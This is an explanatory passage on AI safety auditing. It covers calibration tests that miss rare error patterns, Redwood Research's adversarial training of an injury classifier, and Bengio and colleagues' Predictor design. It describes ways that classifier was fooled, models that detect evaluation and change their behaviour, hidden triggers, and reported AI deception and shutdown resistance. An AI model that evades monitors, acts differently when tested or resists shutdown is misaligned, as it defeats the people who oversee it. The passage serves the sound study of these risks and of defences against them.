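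A test can still miss a large error that affects few queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 fits a pattern for which the true chance of harm is 10 percent, but the model predicts 0.1 percent. A test that accepts whenever a query fits this pattern and harm followed will accept about 10 in a million real cases and about 0.1 in a million cases simulated from the model's predictions. The difference in acceptance rates is about 0.00001, far below any practical ε.

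### Patterns that no test in the class can compute

All these guarantees cover only the tests in the class. If the same model also correctly gives 0.1 percent as its answer to a tenth of all queries, the queries in the pattern make up about one in 1,000 of those that receive this answer.

If a test can pick out the pattern, the auditor sees harm in 10 percent of the matching cases, where the model predicted 0.1 percent, and can correct the prediction given enough examples. If the pattern looks random to every test, then every large group the auditor can form has about one matching case in 1,000 and an observed harm rate of 0.11 percent. Choosing a different large group wouldn't widen the gap between the predicted and observed rates, and more data would only make the estimate of 0.11 percent more precise.

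Dwork and colleagues use a related example to show why this limit is sometimes reasonable. If half of a population is certain to have some outcome, the other half is certain not to, and nobody can feasibly tell them apart, then nobody can do better than predicting 50 percent for everyone. The limit becomes a problem when the model can compute a distinction that its auditors can't. A large network can easily compute patterns that no combination of four attributes captures. A developer can also make a model's behaviour depend on a condition that nobody could feasibly detect by testing the model from outside.

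Stronger tests leave fewer errors outside the protected groups. Fedorova and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether a passage of reasoning weighed several answers, which would be difficult to write as a keyword rule. This requires a model call for each case, so an auditor can run far fewer such tests than checks on combinations of attributes.

### Searching for failures during training

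In adversarial training, developers have people or programs look for a model's failures, train the model on what they find, and repeat the search, rather than fixing the tests in advance. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on a deliberately simple task. A language model received three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that injured a character. The researchers wanted to eliminate cases where the classifier let an injury through.

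The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 examples, about 10 percent of them injurious, and sampled the injurious ones up to five times as often. They then ran three rounds of attacks, each against a classifier trained on the results so far.

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated as less than 5 percent likely to be injurious. This gave 1,492 new training examples.
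2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the versions that still got past the classifier. This gave 12,514 examples, although human labellers judged only about a fifth of them injurious.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave 4,904 examples.

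| Measure | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages blocked in the same test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures became about twice as hard for contractors to find, and the ones they found tended to be less blatant. Performance on ordinary passages stayed the same. The low miss rate came mostly from a very strict threshold, which blocked anything the classifier scored as more than about 0.2 percent likely to be injurious. Raters thought the filtered stories were about as good as the unfiltered ones, but this might not hold for tasks where the model has fewer acceptable outputs.

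The ordinary test was too small to show whether the attacks had made rare failures less common. Two misses in 2,447 injuries are compatible with any true miss rate up to about 0.26 percent. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so the remaining failures had probably been there from the start and three rounds of attacks had missed them.

Redwood later said that its first public account of the project had been too positive and that it had fallen well short of its goal, a classifier that never let an injury through as far as anyone could tell. A follow-up check found that the final classifier had failed to learn its own adversarial examples. It rated more than 99 percent of the held-out tool-assisted passages as more likely harmless than not, although most were injurious. In about 40 minutes, one researcher wrote a passage in which a character's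 eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.1 percent chance of being injurious.

Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style of attack. The team had retrained only once during the final round, so contractors could keep using a trick that worked. The team had also asked for passages with the lowest scores, which produced borderline injuries instead of blatant ones. More frequent retraining and a reward for blatant failures might have done better. Redwood also thought the task was a poor model of the danger, because a small classifier could miss an injury by misunderstanding the story. A test of deliberate or coordinated failure would need a task where only a capable model could fail badly.

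Newer evidence makes it harder to interpret a search that finds no errors. Bengio and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 showing that language models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A model that does this might answer correctly on the contrived passages an attacker writes and fail elsewhere. Forecasts based on near misses would have the same problem.

Adversarial training also needs someone who can recognize a failure. Ziegler and colleagues assume that a slow but reliable process can judge any new example, and people can do this for injuries in short stories. The Predictor's harm queries often have no observed answer, so there may be nobody who can reliably judge its estimates. An attacker could still look for contradictions, such as two phrasings of one request that get very different harm estimates.

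### Whether such patterns arise by accident

Bengio and colleagues reply that ordinary training does not push a Predictor toward a harmful pattern of this kind. They compare the pattern to a needle in a haystack, which training would find reliably only if a signal grew stronger as training got closer to it. Their rules forbid such a signal, and also bar developers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on their performance after release.

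They also consider an inner optimizer, a network that has come to pursue a goal of its own that the training objective never rewarded. They argue that it would still need a coordinated set of wrong answers at the guardrail, so the rarity argument applies to it too. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, which the Explainer's stated reasons would not reveal.

There is good evidence that patterned errors arise without anyone planting them. One example is the overconfidence that Fedorova and colleagues found. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Errors in real networks are therefore not independent, which counts against the rarity argument's figure of 10^(−20,000).

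But these patterns follow the difficulty of the question or the way a model reasoned about it. Nothing suggests that the models made errors because of the consequences those errors would have. Such evidence does exist for language models, including reports of deception and of resistance to shutdown. Those models learned by imitating people, and developers often trained them further on human approval. Bengio and colleagues blame these two influences and design the Predictor to avoid them. The reports show that the danger is real for current systems, but they don't show that it would persist under the Predictor's training, and no trained Predictor yet exists to test.

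Which tests are worth running also depends on whether a pattern of errors is accidental or deliberate. Training is unlikely to accidentally produce a pattern that no efficient test can recognize, because the model would have to learn a complicated rule that barely lowers the loss. Accidental patterns are more likely to come from simple rules, such as trusting a sympathetic tone. An auditor with a rich class of tests has a fair chance of finding these patterns if they are common enough and someone can observe the outcomes.

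A person trying to hide a pattern would have no such preference for simple rules. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has curated the training data adversarially, so their reply doesn't cover deliberate tampering. Developers would have to prevent tampering by controlling who can change the data, the prior and the training code.
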